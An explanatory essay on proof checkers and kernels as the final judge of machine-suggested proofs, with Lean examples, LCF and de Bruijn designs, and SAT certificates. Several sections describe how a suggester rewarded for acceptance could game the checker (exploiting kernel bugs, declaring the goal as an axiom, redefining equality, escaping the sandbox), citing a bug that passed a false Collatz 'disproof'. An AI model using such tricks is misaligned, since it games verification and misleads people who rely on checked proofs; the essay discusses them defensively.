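# Proof checkers as the final judge of machine-suggested proofs

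## What a proof checker does with a suggested proof

A proof checker is a computer program that takes a mathematical claim and a proposed proof, both written in a fully precise language, and checks whether every step of the proof follows the rules of logic. Such programs date from the 1960s. For decades, people wrote nearly all the proofs for them slowly and by hand. Language models now write proofs too, sometimes thousands of lines in a few days. Many of their attempts contain mistakes, and an attempt counts as a proof only if the checker accepts it.

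The claim has to be a *formal statement*, written in a language precise enough for a program to check proofs of it. For example, "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" qualifies only after somebody has defined "number", "even" and "prime" in that language. No checker can determine whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant. People and models write formal statements and proofs in a *proof assistant*, which is software such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. Most of a proof assistant helps the writer, and only the *kernel*, also called the proof checker, determines whether a proof is valid.

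### From "p and q" to "q and p"

Take any two statements, p and q, and suppose that "p and q" holds. Then "q and p" holds as well. Nobody needs a computer for this, but the example is small enough to follow all the way from suggestion to verdict. The Lean project's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, proves it in one line. The formal statement looks like this, with the proof still missing after the sign `:=`:

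```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
```

`Prop` is Lean's word for the collection of all statements, and `∧` means "and". `(h : p ∧ q)` gives the name `h` to the assumption that p and q both hold. The statement to be proved, `q ∧ p`, comes after the last colon.

Lean treats a statement as a *type* and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of `p` has the type `p`, just as 7 has the type "natural number", so proving `p` means building an object of type `p`. Writing down the theorem creates a *goal*, which consists of a statement that still needs a proof and the assumptions available for proving it. Here the goal is `q ∧ p`, and the only useful assumption is `h`.

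Lean's library has all the functions needed here. `And.left h` gives a proof of p, and `And.right h` gives a proof of q. `And.intro` combines a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of "the one and the other", in that order.

Suppose a language model suggests this:

```lean
And.intro (And.left h) (And.right h)
```

The suggestion uses the right ingredients and leaves nothing out. It is in fact a faultless proof, but of `p ∧ q`, which was the assumption. The halves are in their original order. A correct suggestion swaps them:

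```lean
And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Neither line is quite what the kernel receives. `And.intro` can join any two statements, and the writer has not said which two. The *elaborator*, the software that turns what a user or model writes into the kernel's language, fills such gaps. Its output is a *proof term*, the complete low-level proof object. For the correct suggestion the term is:

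```lean
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The `@` signs show that every gap is now filled. The first line makes the whole proof a function that takes any p, any q and a proof of `p ∧ q`, and returns a proof of `q ∧ p`.

The kernel then infers the type of each piece, starting from the smallest. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, sets out the rules for doing this. The main rule in this example is that when a term applies a function to an argument, the argument's type must equal the type the function expects.

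1. `h` has type `p ∧ q`, because the first line of the term introduces it with that type.
2. `And.right`, set to p and q, expects a proof of `p ∧ q`. It gets `h`, which is one, so the result has type `q`.
3. `And.left` expects the same thing and also gets `h`. The result has type `p`.
4. `And.intro`, set to q and p, expects a proof of q and then a proof of p. It gets both in that order, so the result has type `q ∧ p`.
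5. The kernel compares the type it has inferred for the whole term with the statement of the theorem. They agree, and Lean adds `swap` to its stock of theorems, where later proofs can use it.

The wrong suggestion fails however the elaborator fills the gaps. If the elaborator sets `And.intro` to join q to p, as the goal requires, the first argument must be a proof of q, but `And.left h` has type `p`, so step 4 fails. If it sets `And.intro` to join p to q, steps 1 to 4 succeed, but step 5 fails because the finished term has type `p ∧ q` and the theorem's statement is `q ∧ p`.

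Although `p ∧ q` and `q ∧ p` are logically equivalent, the kernel treats them as different statements because its comparison is much narrower than logical equivalence. It can unfold definitions and carry out calculations, so 2 + 3 and 5 count as equal, but two variables match only if they are the same variable, and p and q are not. Anyone who wants to use the two statements interchangeably has to prove that they are equivalent and put that proof into the term.

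In everyday use, the elaborator's own type check normally stops such a simple bad term before it reaches the kernel. Lean reports the failure as an "application type mismatch", giving the type it found (here p) and the type it needed (here q). The elaborator's check is a convenience and can miss errors. In *MetaEval failed to be synthesized for elaboration result*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Baliuka (2024) described a malformed term, built by hand, that Lean's `#check` command displayed without error. The error surfaced only when a declaration used the term. Another participant, Kyle Miller, explained that Lean relies on elaborators to produce well-typed terms, and that the only way he knew to have the kernel check a term was to submit it as part of a new declaration. He also proposed a change that made `#check` stricter, but a term that displays without error still has not passed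 the kernel.

### Tactics and proof scripts

For longer theorems people and models seldom write out proof terms. They write *tactics*, commands that turn a goal into simpler goals and build part of the proof along the way. A sequence of tactics is a *proof script*. Here is one for the same theorem:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact And.right h
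  case right => exact And.left h
```

The word `by` begins a tactic script. The tactic `apply And.intro` replaces the goal `q ∧ p` with two smaller goals, q and p, which Lean labels `left` and `right`. The tactic `exact` closes a goal by supplying a term of the right type. Once no goals remain, the tactics have built a proof term, which the kernel checks exactly as before.

If a model put `exact And.left h` on the third line, the checker would report an error at that line, with the goal q still open. Scripts are a convenient form for machine suggestions because the checker reports where the script failed and which goals the next attempt has to prove.

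The kernel does not receive the script. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) distinguishes the proof document, which is the script, from the proof object, which is the low-level construction, and notes that a checker of proof objects ignores the document. Tactics can therefore be complicated and buggy without undermining the check. According to the Lean reference manual, a bug in a tactic can at worst cause a confusing error message, because the kernel still has to check any term the tactic produces. Paulson, who created Isabelle, still wants scripts to be readable. Sceptical mathematicians may want reassurance that does not rest on a computer, and a legible proof can expose a wrong definition, since the steps will not go as a reader expects.

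### Axioms

A proof assistant accepts some statements, called *axioms*, without proof, and a theorem may depend on them. When someone declares an axiom, the kernel checks that the statement is well-formed, but not that it is true. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual demonstrates the danger by declaring a false statement as an axiom and then proving in a single line that 2 equals 5. A suggester that could not prove `swap` could likewise declare it as an axiom, and the kernel would accept it.

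The kernel establishes that a statement follows from certain axioms. Lean tracks which axioms each theorem uses, and a command prints the list. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms that logicians know to be consistent. The proof of `swap` uses no axioms. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets a writer leave a gap to fill later. It works through a special axiom that can prove anything, so a theorem that depends on that axiom has no finished proof.

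### Who wrote the proof makes no difference

None of the five steps above depends on where the proof term came from. For example, Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching program for arithmetic whose entire trusted checker is 234 lines long. Its central function takes a list of assumptions, a proof term and a formula, and returns true or false. It has no input for the author's name or degree of confidence, so it treats a student's proof the same way as a language model's proof with a stated confidence of 99 percent. It would also treat a string of random symbols the same way if they happened to form a valid term.

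A proof term doesn't count as a proof until it has been checked. Anybody can label a node "implication introduction", but the label does not make the step valid. The checker rejects a proof with one bad step in ten thousand lines, however good the idea behind it. The checker is only as reliable as its kernel's code, so designers try to keep kernels small and separate from everything else.

### Finding a proof and checking one

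The kernel checks a term by going through its parts and applying a fixed rule to each. Finding the term can be much harder. Suppose a theorem needs a script of twenty tactics, and ten tactics look reasonable at each point. Checking one script means running twenty commands, while searching for it could mean trying 10²⁰ scripts.

A faster computer would help with that number, but nobody can calculate in advance how long a search might need to be. This follows from work in the 1930s by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who independently showed that no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. If some formula gave an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof, a program could check every candidate up to that length and so determine whether the statement has a proof, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible in general. A program can still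 generate candidates from the shortest upwards, and it will eventually reach a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and an onlooker can't tell from an unfinished search whether there is a proof still to be found.

A correct proof can fail because the checker runs out of time. To compare two types, the kernel may have to calculate, and some calculations are very long. Spelling out more of the intermediate steps usually helps. The Lean manual acknowledges that a person can construct input on which the type checker never stops, but it reports no known case outside code written for that purpose and says the defect does not let false statements through.

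This is one reason to read a rejection narrowly, as meaning only that this term did not pass as a proof of this statement. The suggestion with the halves in the wrong order failed, but `swap` is still a theorem. To show that a statement is false, someone has to write a proof of its negation that the kernel accepts. A thousand failed attempts by a strong model may hint that something is wrong with the statement, but they do not refute it. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved within a given system. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof.

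So the hard part is guessing well, and a wrong guess does little harm if a reliable program can test it. This is the reason to build a *neurosymbolic* system, which here means one where a learned part proposes proofs and a rule-based part accepts or rejects them. The learned part, usually a language model, is the *suggester*. It may offer a single tactic or a complete proof, and nobody has to trust it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives a first-hand account of using such a system. A researcher on verified compilers asked Anthropic's Claude Code to prove in Rocq that one stage of a compiler is correct, and pointed it to an existing proof about a related stage as a model. Claude Code wrote a script, ran it through Rocq, read the error messages and tried again, often for hours without supervision. After about four days it had a complete proof of some 7,800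 lines. The researcher had needed several months to write a comparable proof by hand. She gave Claude Code hints in plain English when it got stuck, but wrote none of the proof code.

In 1961, before any of these systems existed, John McCarthy wrote that combining proof checking with proof-finding heuristics would let mathematicians try out ideas that were "still quite vague", as Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk recount in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*. N.G. de Bruijn began work in Eindhoven in 1967 on Automath, the first system to represent proofs as typed objects, and his group used it to check an entire textbook on the foundations of analysis. Robin Milner developed Stanford LCF in 1972. Its stored proofs kept filling the computer's memory, so its successor, Edinburgh LCF, kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. Edinburgh LCF appeared in 1975 and also introduced tactics, according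 to Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025). Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand started Coq in 1984, on a theory that owed much to Automath, and Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Mathematicians mostly ignored these systems until the late 2010s, when, by Paulson's account, Kevin Buzzard's campaigning brought large numbers of them to Lean. Language models followed, and at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Harmonic's system Aristotle performed at gold-medal level, with a Lean-checked proof for each of its solutions.

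## Why the checker should be small and separate from the suggester

A sound checker lets people rely on a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. A statement is *derivable* if it follows from the permitted axioms by the rules of the logic, and a checker is *sound* if it accepts a statement and a proof together only when the statement is derivable. Every statement that a sound checker accepts is therefore derivable, whatever suggested the proof.

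If a weak model replaces a strong one as the suggester, the checker will accept fewer proofs, but each accepted statement will be as well supported as before.

A checker can also err by rejecting a valid proof. Somebody then loses a theorem, but the proof's author usually notices. Accepting an invalid proof is worse, because the error can go unnoticed while other proofs build on it. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) recall that in several years of checking proofs with a system called Twelf, they found occasional bugs but never saw it accept an invalid proof. They add that they had not tested Twelf the way an attacker would.

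### The premises

The argument applies to a real checker only if its rules are consistent, its code applies them correctly, the hardware runs the code correctly, and the suggester cannot alter the verdict. The software and hardware that must work for these conditions to hold are called the *trusted computing base*.

Consistency comes first because inconsistent rules allow a proof of every statement. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of his day by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Ernst Zermelo's axioms avoid the contradiction by restricting which sets one may form, and type theory avoids it by making Russell's set a syntax error. Lean uses type theory, but most mathematicians learned set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reassures them with a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner.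 Werner translated standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce one in the extended set theory, where mathematicians have found none in decades of work. This is good evidence, and nobody can expect a proof that assumes nothing, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

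The code is a more likely source of trouble. In an earlier article, Hales estimated that ordinary software ships with about one undetected bug per hundred lines. Appel and colleagues cite a rate of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines, measured in early web browsers that ran Java. At that rate, nanoda, a checker for Lean with under 5,000 lines of code, would contain one or two such bugs, and a program of 100,000 lines would contain more than thirty. The absolute numbers mean little because proof checkers are not browsers, but the ratio is a fair reason to prefer the smaller program. A person can also read 5,000 lines from beginning to end.

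The compiler that turns the checker's source code into machine instructions is also part of the trusted computing base. Appel and colleagues worried that an attacker might have written the compiler to insert a back door. Their checker compiles to about 3,900 instructions, few enough for a patient person to compare with the source.

Another way to deal with coding mistakes is to prove that there are none. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker for Lean that comes with a formal proof of consistency, which shows that everything the checker accepts has a model in set theory. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy human supervision. By the argument above, that is no reason to doubt the proof, since Lean's official kernel has checked it. But the proof assumes that the set theory is consistent, and it does not cover the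 compiler or the runtime, the software that a compiled program needs while it runs.

Hardware faults are easier to handle. A faulty memory chip can flip a bit and turn a rejection into an acceptance. But such faults are rare and unrelated to the proof's content, so a second run on another machine will almost certainly expose one.

The last premise, that the suggester cannot alter the verdict, is the reason to keep the two programs separate. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) rejects protecting Lean's kernel by limiting what its elaborator can build, because an attacker could skip the elaborator and write compiled files directly, or modify memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad terms on its own, in its own *process*, a running program whose memory other programs cannot normally change. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), one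 recent kernel bug could be exploited only by a hostile program inside the kernel's process, where such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

Even a tiny checker needs protection from the suggester. Peano Lab, the teaching program with the 234-line checker, is written in Python, which lets a programmer redefine what "equal" means for a new kind of object. A suggester could therefore submit a proof containing an object defined to equal every formula. To prevent this, the checker accepts only objects of the exact kinds it defines. An automatic test also fails if the checker imports code from the proof-search engine.

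The suggester must not choose the axioms or the statement to be proved either, because it could then declare the theorem as an axiom, or replace it with a trivial one and prove that. In the arrangement that Appel and colleagues describe, the untrusted party supplies only the proof.

Reservoir, Lean's package index, hosts the documentation for a program that checks untrusted Lean proofs. The documentation lists the conditions for the program's guarantee, which include a correct kernel, a sandbox (a restricted environment for running untrusted code) that the submitted code cannot escape, and a user account without special privileges.

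### What a flaw changes

Suppose that a checker has a flaw, and that a random attempt at a proof has a one in 10⁹ chance of hitting it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10⁸ attempts hits the flaw is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁸) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095.

People submitting 10,000 proofs a day would need 27 years to make that many attempts, and even then they would have more than a 90 percent chance of never encountering the flaw. A rare flaw is a tolerable risk when honest humans write the proofs.

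This estimate assumes that earlier attempts don't make later ones more likely to hit the flaw. That assumption fails for a model that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts, because training strengthens whatever led to acceptance, whether it was a valid proof or a trick.

Suppose exploiting a flaw in the checker requires getting nine details right at once, each with a one in ten chance. Blind guessing takes 10⁹ attempts on average. If error messages show which details are already right, the suggester can work out the details one at a time, in about ten attempts each, or about ninety in all. A model that can read the checker's source code might need only one attempt.

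Robert Pollack wrote in 1996 that a bug in the compiler or another part of the platform was unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof. Appel and colleagues replied that a human attacker can study a copy of the checker and its compiler, find a bug, and then design a proof that triggers it. Pollack's estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, but their objection applies when the person submitting a proof gains from having a bad one accepted.

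The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, together with code that exploits bugs or sets out to mislead. The classification concerns precautions, which are needed even though a model may not intend to deceive anyone, because a search that rewards acceptance can still find a flaw in the checking. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, because of a bug.

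A single flaw in the checker can make its acceptance of any proof unreliable. If the flaw lets the checker accept a proof of a contradiction, every other statement follows by ordinary logic, including the ones people most want to prove. A better suggester increases this risk because it is more likely to find the flaw.

### LCF: only the kernel can make a theorem

Proof assistants keep the trusted part apart from the rest in two classic ways. The older surviving design is that of Edinburgh LCF, the 1970s system that kept theorems and discarded their proofs. Milner designed a programming language, ML, to support it. In ML a programmer can declare an *abstract type*, a kind of value that only a fixed list of functions can create. LCF has an abstract type called `thm`, for "theorem". A toy kernel in a modern dialect of ML, just large enough for the "q and p" example, would offer this to the rest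 of the program:

```ocaml
module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume    : formula -> thm
  val conjunct1 : thm -> thm
  val conjunct2 : thm -> thm
  val conj      : thm -> thm -> thm
end
```

The listing names the type `thm` but hides how the kernel stores a theorem. Code outside the kernel can therefore create a theorem only by calling the four functions, each of which applies one rule of logic. In the steps below, `⊢` separates a theorem's assumptions from its conclusion.

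1. `assume` takes the formula `p ∧ q` and returns the theorem `p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q`. Call it `h`.
2. `conjunct2 h` returns `p ∧ q ⊢ q`.
3. `conjunct1 h` returns `p ∧ q ⊢ p`.
4. `conj` joins the results of steps 2 and 3, in that order, and returns `p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p`.

Applying `conjunct1` to a theorem whose conclusion is not an "and" statement fails and returns no theorem. After step 4, the program can discard everything but the result, because the existence of a value of type `thm` is the evidence that the theorem was proved.

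The suggestion that put the halves in the wrong order, `conj (conjunct1 h) (conjunct2 h)`, would still produce a valid theorem here, `p ∧ q ⊢ p ∧ q`. An LCF kernel only makes theorems, so comparing the result with the goal is a separate step.

Tactics are ordinary ML programs that ultimately call the kernel's functions, so a bug in a tactic cannot produce a theorem the rules do not allow. *Checking foundational proof certificates for first-order logic* (Chihani, Miller and Renaud) compares this protection to a seal against "code injection attacks".

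The protection is only as strong as the programming language, because tactics run in the same process as the kernel. Kubota reports that Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's main developers, has pointed out that the proof assistant HOL Light has a provably safe kernel but runs in OCaml, a dialect of ML that he calls unsafe. Wenzel also warned that no LCF-style system has ever been completely correct. This worry is remote for a human user who wants true theorems, but less so when a model writes the tactic code that runs alongside the kernel.

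### The de Bruijn criterion: proofs that strangers can recheck

The other classic design stores the proof. A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the founder of Automath, if anyone who doubts a proof can recheck it with a small independent program. Paulson quotes this definition from Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk. A skeptic could recheck the Lean proof of `swap` as follows.

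1. The author's copy of Lean runs the script and builds the proof term.
2. An export program writes the term to a file, together with the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems it uses.
3. The sceptic loads the file into a separate checker, which checks the term in the same way as Lean's own kernel.

The sceptic has to trust only the logic, their own checker and the computer it runs on, not the author's tactics, elaborator or kernel. Anyone can write the checker, in any programming language. Lean's official kernel is in C++, and Chris Bailey wrote another checker, nanoda, in Rust. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker written in Lean itself, which can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

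This design suits untrusted suggesters well because the exported file is plain data that the checker never runs. A model's code and the sceptic's checker therefore never have to share a process. De Moura calls this isolation one of the main advantages of proof terms.

### Paulson's case for LCF

Paulson has long argued against storing proofs, at first because they took up too much memory. The computer that ran Stanford LCF in 1972 could address little more than one megabyte, and dozens of researchers shared it. In 2022 Paulson had 32 gigabytes and still found it easy to run out, because proofs had grown as fast as computers. An LCF system avoids the problem by not storing proofs, but Paulson grants that a sceptic then has to trust its kernel, because there is no certificate for anyone else to check.

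In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after the Collatz affair, Paulson (2026) compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown. In the Collatz case the backup failed too, because the independent checker nanoda also accepted the false proof. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

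Paulson also blames the failure on larger kernels. Systems that store proofs seem to put more into their kernels. The kernels of Lean and Rocq have built-in rules for *inductive types*, which are types defined by a list of ways to build their members. The natural numbers are an example, since every natural number is either zero or the successor of another. He says that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions, and that the Collatz bug came from Lean's rules for a complicated kind of inductive type.

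Simple type theory, the logic of HOL Light and of Isabelle's main version, starts from much less, so its users construct the richer notions from the basic axioms. For instance, they define the even numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n, and then prove that such a set exists. Recursive functions take more work. Users have to find an ordering in which every recursive call moves to a smaller input and no chain of smaller inputs goes on forever, and then prove by induction that a function satisfying the desired equations exists. Paulson compares the labour to breaking rocks, but the code that automates it lies outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code cannot create a contradiction.

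Paulson's claim about independent checkers needed qualifying two days later, when de Moura reported that a follow-up search with an AI system had found more bugs in the Lean kernel, and that nanoda caught every one of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem, so Paulson's statement may still have been literally correct. But a suggester rewarded for acceptance is in effect also searching for such bugs, and nanoda would have stopped it from exploiting any of these.

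Paulson's point about kernel size seems right, but it supports a simple logic more than it counts against stored proofs. The two choices are separate. The checker that Appel and colleagues built works entirely on stored proofs, yet its program has only 803 lines. Paulson says he isn't sure why type theories like Lean's need recursion in the kernel. For machine-written proofs, the best combination would be a simple logic, which leaves fewer rules to get wrong, and stored proofs, which keep the suggester's code away from the checker.

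### Certificates from solvers

The suggester and checker can also be separated without a proof assistant. A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and determines whether any choice of values makes it true. If the solver finds such a choice, anyone can confirm it by substituting the values into the formula. A "no" answer rules out all 2ⁿ combinations for n variables, but on its own it gives the reader nothing to check. Many solvers therefore write out a *certificate*, a record that a simple program can use to confirm the answer.

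Take a formula that requires all four of these conditions, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

- a ∨ b
- a ∨ ¬b
- ¬a ∨ b
- ¬a ∨ ¬b

No values of a and b satisfy all four conditions. One common style of certificate, called RUP ("reverse unit propagation"), lists further conditions, each of which must follow from the earlier ones by a mechanical test. To test a condition, the checker assumes it is false. It then looks for conditions where every option but one is false, which forces the last option to be true, and continues until it reaches a contradiction. If it never does, it rejects the certificate.

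Here the certificate needs only two entries. The first is the condition "a". If a is false, a ∨ b forces b to be true and a ∨ ¬b forces b to be false. This is a contradiction, so the checker adds "a" to the list. The second entry is the empty condition, which nothing can satisfy. Since a is now true, ¬a ∨ b forces b to be true and ¬a ∨ ¬b forces it to be false. This contradiction follows without any assumption, so the original formula has no solution.

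Whether a solver found "a" through an elaborate search in heavily optimised code or a language model guessed it, the checker needs only the forcing rule. Chihani and colleagues mention RUP as a format that a program can check with very little working memory. They also explain that checking each answer makes more sense than proving the solver correct, because solvers keep changing and often include experimental ideas. A proof about one version would take a great deal of work and soon be out of date.

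Certificates have drawbacks too. Each format needs its own checker, so a user of many solvers must trust many checkers. Chihani and colleagues propose a single kernel, with small untrusted programs that translate each format into steps the kernel can check. A faulty translation program can make the kernel reject a good certificate, but not accept a false formula. A certificate also covers only the formula that the solver received. If somebody translated a scheduling problem or a piece of mathematics into true-or-false variables, that translation must be justified separately.

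### What a small checker costs

Writing proofs and checking them make opposite demands on software. *Metamath and Metamath Zero 2*, a set of slides on two proof systems with very small cores, points out that people write a proof once, with creativity and a lot of help from the machine, and computers then check it many times. The slides conclude that a good proof assistant is big and a good kernel is small, though published checkers vary widely in size.

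| Checker | Logic or system | Size in lines |
|---|---|---|
| Peano Lab | arithmetic (teaching) | 234 |
| Wright (1994) | higher-order logic | about 530, core only |
| Harrison and Slind (1994) | higher-order logic | about 750, kernel only |
| Appel and colleagues | higher-order logic, for machine code | 803, plus 1,865 of axioms and definitions |
| nanoda | Lean | under 5,000 |
| Wong (1995) | higher-order logic | 10,917 |

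Line counts are not strictly comparable across programming languages. Appel and colleagues, who collected the figures for the three checkers from the 1990s, estimate that ML needs about half as many lines as C for this kind of work.

Their own project is the most careful study of what it takes to keep a checker small, because they set out to build the smallest one that could do a real job, in this case *proof-carrying code*. A stranger sends a program in machine code, along with a proof that it will never run an illegal instruction or touch memory outside its allotted range. The receiving computer checks the proof before it runs the program. The checker uses no library functions, since libraries have bugs, and calls the operating system only to read its input and to quit. More than half of its 803 lines are the parser, which reads the axioms and definitions. Type checking and the comparison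 of terms take 167 lines.

The first drawback of a small checker is longer proofs. Twelf, like Lean, lets people leave out whatever the software can infer from context. Having the small checker fill these gaps would add about 5,000 lines of Twelf's code to the trusted computing base, but proofs that spell everything out can be exponentially larger. For example, a term might contain two copies of a smaller term, each of which contains two copies of a still smaller one, and so on for thirty levels. Written out in full, it contains about a billion copies of the smallest term. Appel and colleagues avoided this by storing each repeated part once and pointing to it wherever it occurs, so thirty levels need only about thirty entries. Their sample proof, a set of lemmas for reasoning about real programs, still had more than four million entries.

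The checker was reasonably fast despite its small size. It type-checked the sample proof in 9.4 seconds, against 43.8 seconds for Twelf, although Twelf had already prepared the proof. An earlier version of the checker was more than ten times slower because it spent most of its time replacing variables inside terms. Skipping terms that had no variables to replace made it faster. Anyone writing a checker will be tempted to add such shortcuts, but each one adds code that must be trusted.

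Lean checkers have also become faster. In 2024, Carneiro's checker ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official kernel. Con-leche now executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The volume of machine-written proof is now the harder problem. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines after 11 days. De Moura mentions another project of more than 50 million lines, and says the current way of exporting proofs to external checkers does not scale to proofs this large. Lean's developers are working on more compact files, and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

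Authors find it hardest to keep a kernel minimal when it must handle arithmetic. Pure logic can define every number from zero by repeatedly adding one, but 5,634 then takes 5,634 steps to write. Binary notation is shorter, but a typical machine instruction would still take 32 symbols, and proofs about programs contain many such numbers. Appel and colleagues therefore built addition, multiplication and division of numbers below 2³² into their checker. This took 55 lines and avoided millions of lines of axioms. They decided against Twelf's own extension for exact fractions, which was far more general but 1,950 lines long.

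Few people would object to those 55 lines, but the same reasoning supports further additions. Chihani and colleagues discuss the *Poincaré principle*, a common rule that a proof should leave out calculations and the checker should redo them. If the calculation is complicated, the checker needs either a fast built-in version, which enlarges the trusted computing base, or a naive one that may run for far too long. Lean's runtime includes a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and de Moura lists it among the places where a bug could still affect con-leche. Some Lean proofs rely on compiled code for their calculations, so a reader must also trust the whole compiler.

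A checker can also be extended without anyone having to take the additions on trust. *A self-verifying theorem prover* describes a system that starts with a checker so simple that people can judge it by reading it. This Level 1 checker accepts only the most primitive steps of logic. Level 2 also accepts some larger steps, which make proofs shorter and faster to check, and a formal proof establishes that anything Level 2 accepts could also be proved at Level 1. The levels continue up to Level 11, which resembles a full-scale automatic prover. Verifying each level takes so much labour that for a long time few projects could do it. Con-leche suggests that models may greatly reduce that labour.

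### The proofs people keep

The de Bruijn criterion assumes that there is a stored proof for someone else to check. *What is a formal proof?*, a post by the mathematician Andrej Bauer on the blog Mathematics and Computation, argues that in practice there usually isn't one. Users of Coq, as Rocq was then called, hardly ever download the compiled files that contain proof terms. They download the scripts and rerun them on their own computers.

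Bauer adds that even a proof term is incomplete. Lean's kernel can calculate, so a proof that 2 + 3 = 5 need only contain the claim that both sides are the same. The kernel works through the steps of the calculation when it checks the proof but doesn't record them. A full record would be enormous, and Bauer doubts that storing it would make anybody more confident. He thinks a second, independently written kernel would do more.

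Günter Rote, a reader, objected in the comments. He wanted every proof assistant to output a complete proof that a simple program could check in time proportional to the proof's length, so that nobody had to rely on one large piece of software. He cited the proof of the Kepler conjecture, whose exported version, about 100 megabytes compressed, reportedly ran much faster than the original scripts. Another commenter, Matt Oliveri, replied that the scripts were slow because they repeated the search for a proof each time. He thought a script that recorded only the successful steps could run faster than the exported version.

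Bauer is right that people keep proof scripts, and Lean's users also mostly share scripts. But he was writing about mathematicians who cooperate, and he accepted that the requirements are completely different in adversarial situations such as proof-carrying code. An unreviewed proof from a model should be treated as adversarial too, because rerunning its script means running code the model wrote. A checker that reads an exported proof term runs none of that code.

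Lean's developers have combined the two. Their `lake check` command, released with version 4.35.0 in 2026, exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with a stripped-down copy of the official kernel, all inside a sandbox. People can keep storing scripts, and the proof terms need to exist only during the check.

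## Using a model to propose proof steps and steer the search

A proof assistant can run one tactic at a time and show the remaining goals, so a program can build a proof step by step, testing each tactic before suggesting the next.

1. A model reads the current goal and its assumptions as text and proposes several tactics.
2. The proof assistant runs each tactic. Some cause errors. The others close the goal or replace it with new goals.
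3. The program records the results in a *search tree*, in which each goal branches into the goals that its tactics produced.
4. A search procedure chooses an open goal anywhere in the tree, and the loop starts again from there.

The loop ends when the tree contains a complete proof or the time runs out. The kernel then checks any complete proof as it would any other.

### A search with 20 tactics

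For example, a search might try to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 = n holds by calculation, but 0 + n = n needs a proof. Lean's library has one, which the search in this example may not use. For each goal, the model proposes four tactics, gives each a probability, and estimates how many more tactics each new branch will need. The tactics are real, but the probabilities and estimates are invented.

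| Tactic | What it tries | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rfl` | show that both sides are equal by calculation | 0.40 | error |
| `cases' n with k` | treat n = 0 and n = k + 1 separately | 0.30 | two goals, estimate 2 |
| `induction' n with k ih` | the same, but assume the claim for k | 0.20 | two goals, estimate 3 |
| `exact Nat.add_zero n` | use the library's proof of n + 0 = n | 0.10 | error |

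Both successful tactics leave the goals `0 + 0 = 0` and `0 + (k + 1) = k + 1`. The search tries the `cases'` branch first because its estimate is lower. It starts with the harder goal, since a proof of the easy one is useless without it. Three of the next four tactics fail, and the other regroups the sum to give `0 + k + 1 = k + 1`. From there, three more fail and a fourth removes the 1 from both sides, leaving `0 + k = k`, which is the original goal with a different letter. The branch has made no progress, because any proof of this goal would also have proved the original.

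The search raises its estimate for this branch and turns to the `induction'` branch. There the harder goal comes with an extra assumption, `ih`, which states that 0 + k = k. Again three tactics fail, but the fourth adds 1 to both sides of `ih` and closes the goal. For `0 + 0 = 0`, three tactics fail and `rfl` succeeds. The finished script is short:

```lean
theorem zero_plus (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n := by
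  induction' n with k ih
  · rfl
  · exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
```

The model proposed 20 tactics for five goals. Fourteen failed, three led into the dead end, and three make up the proof.

### Choosing facts, tactics and goals

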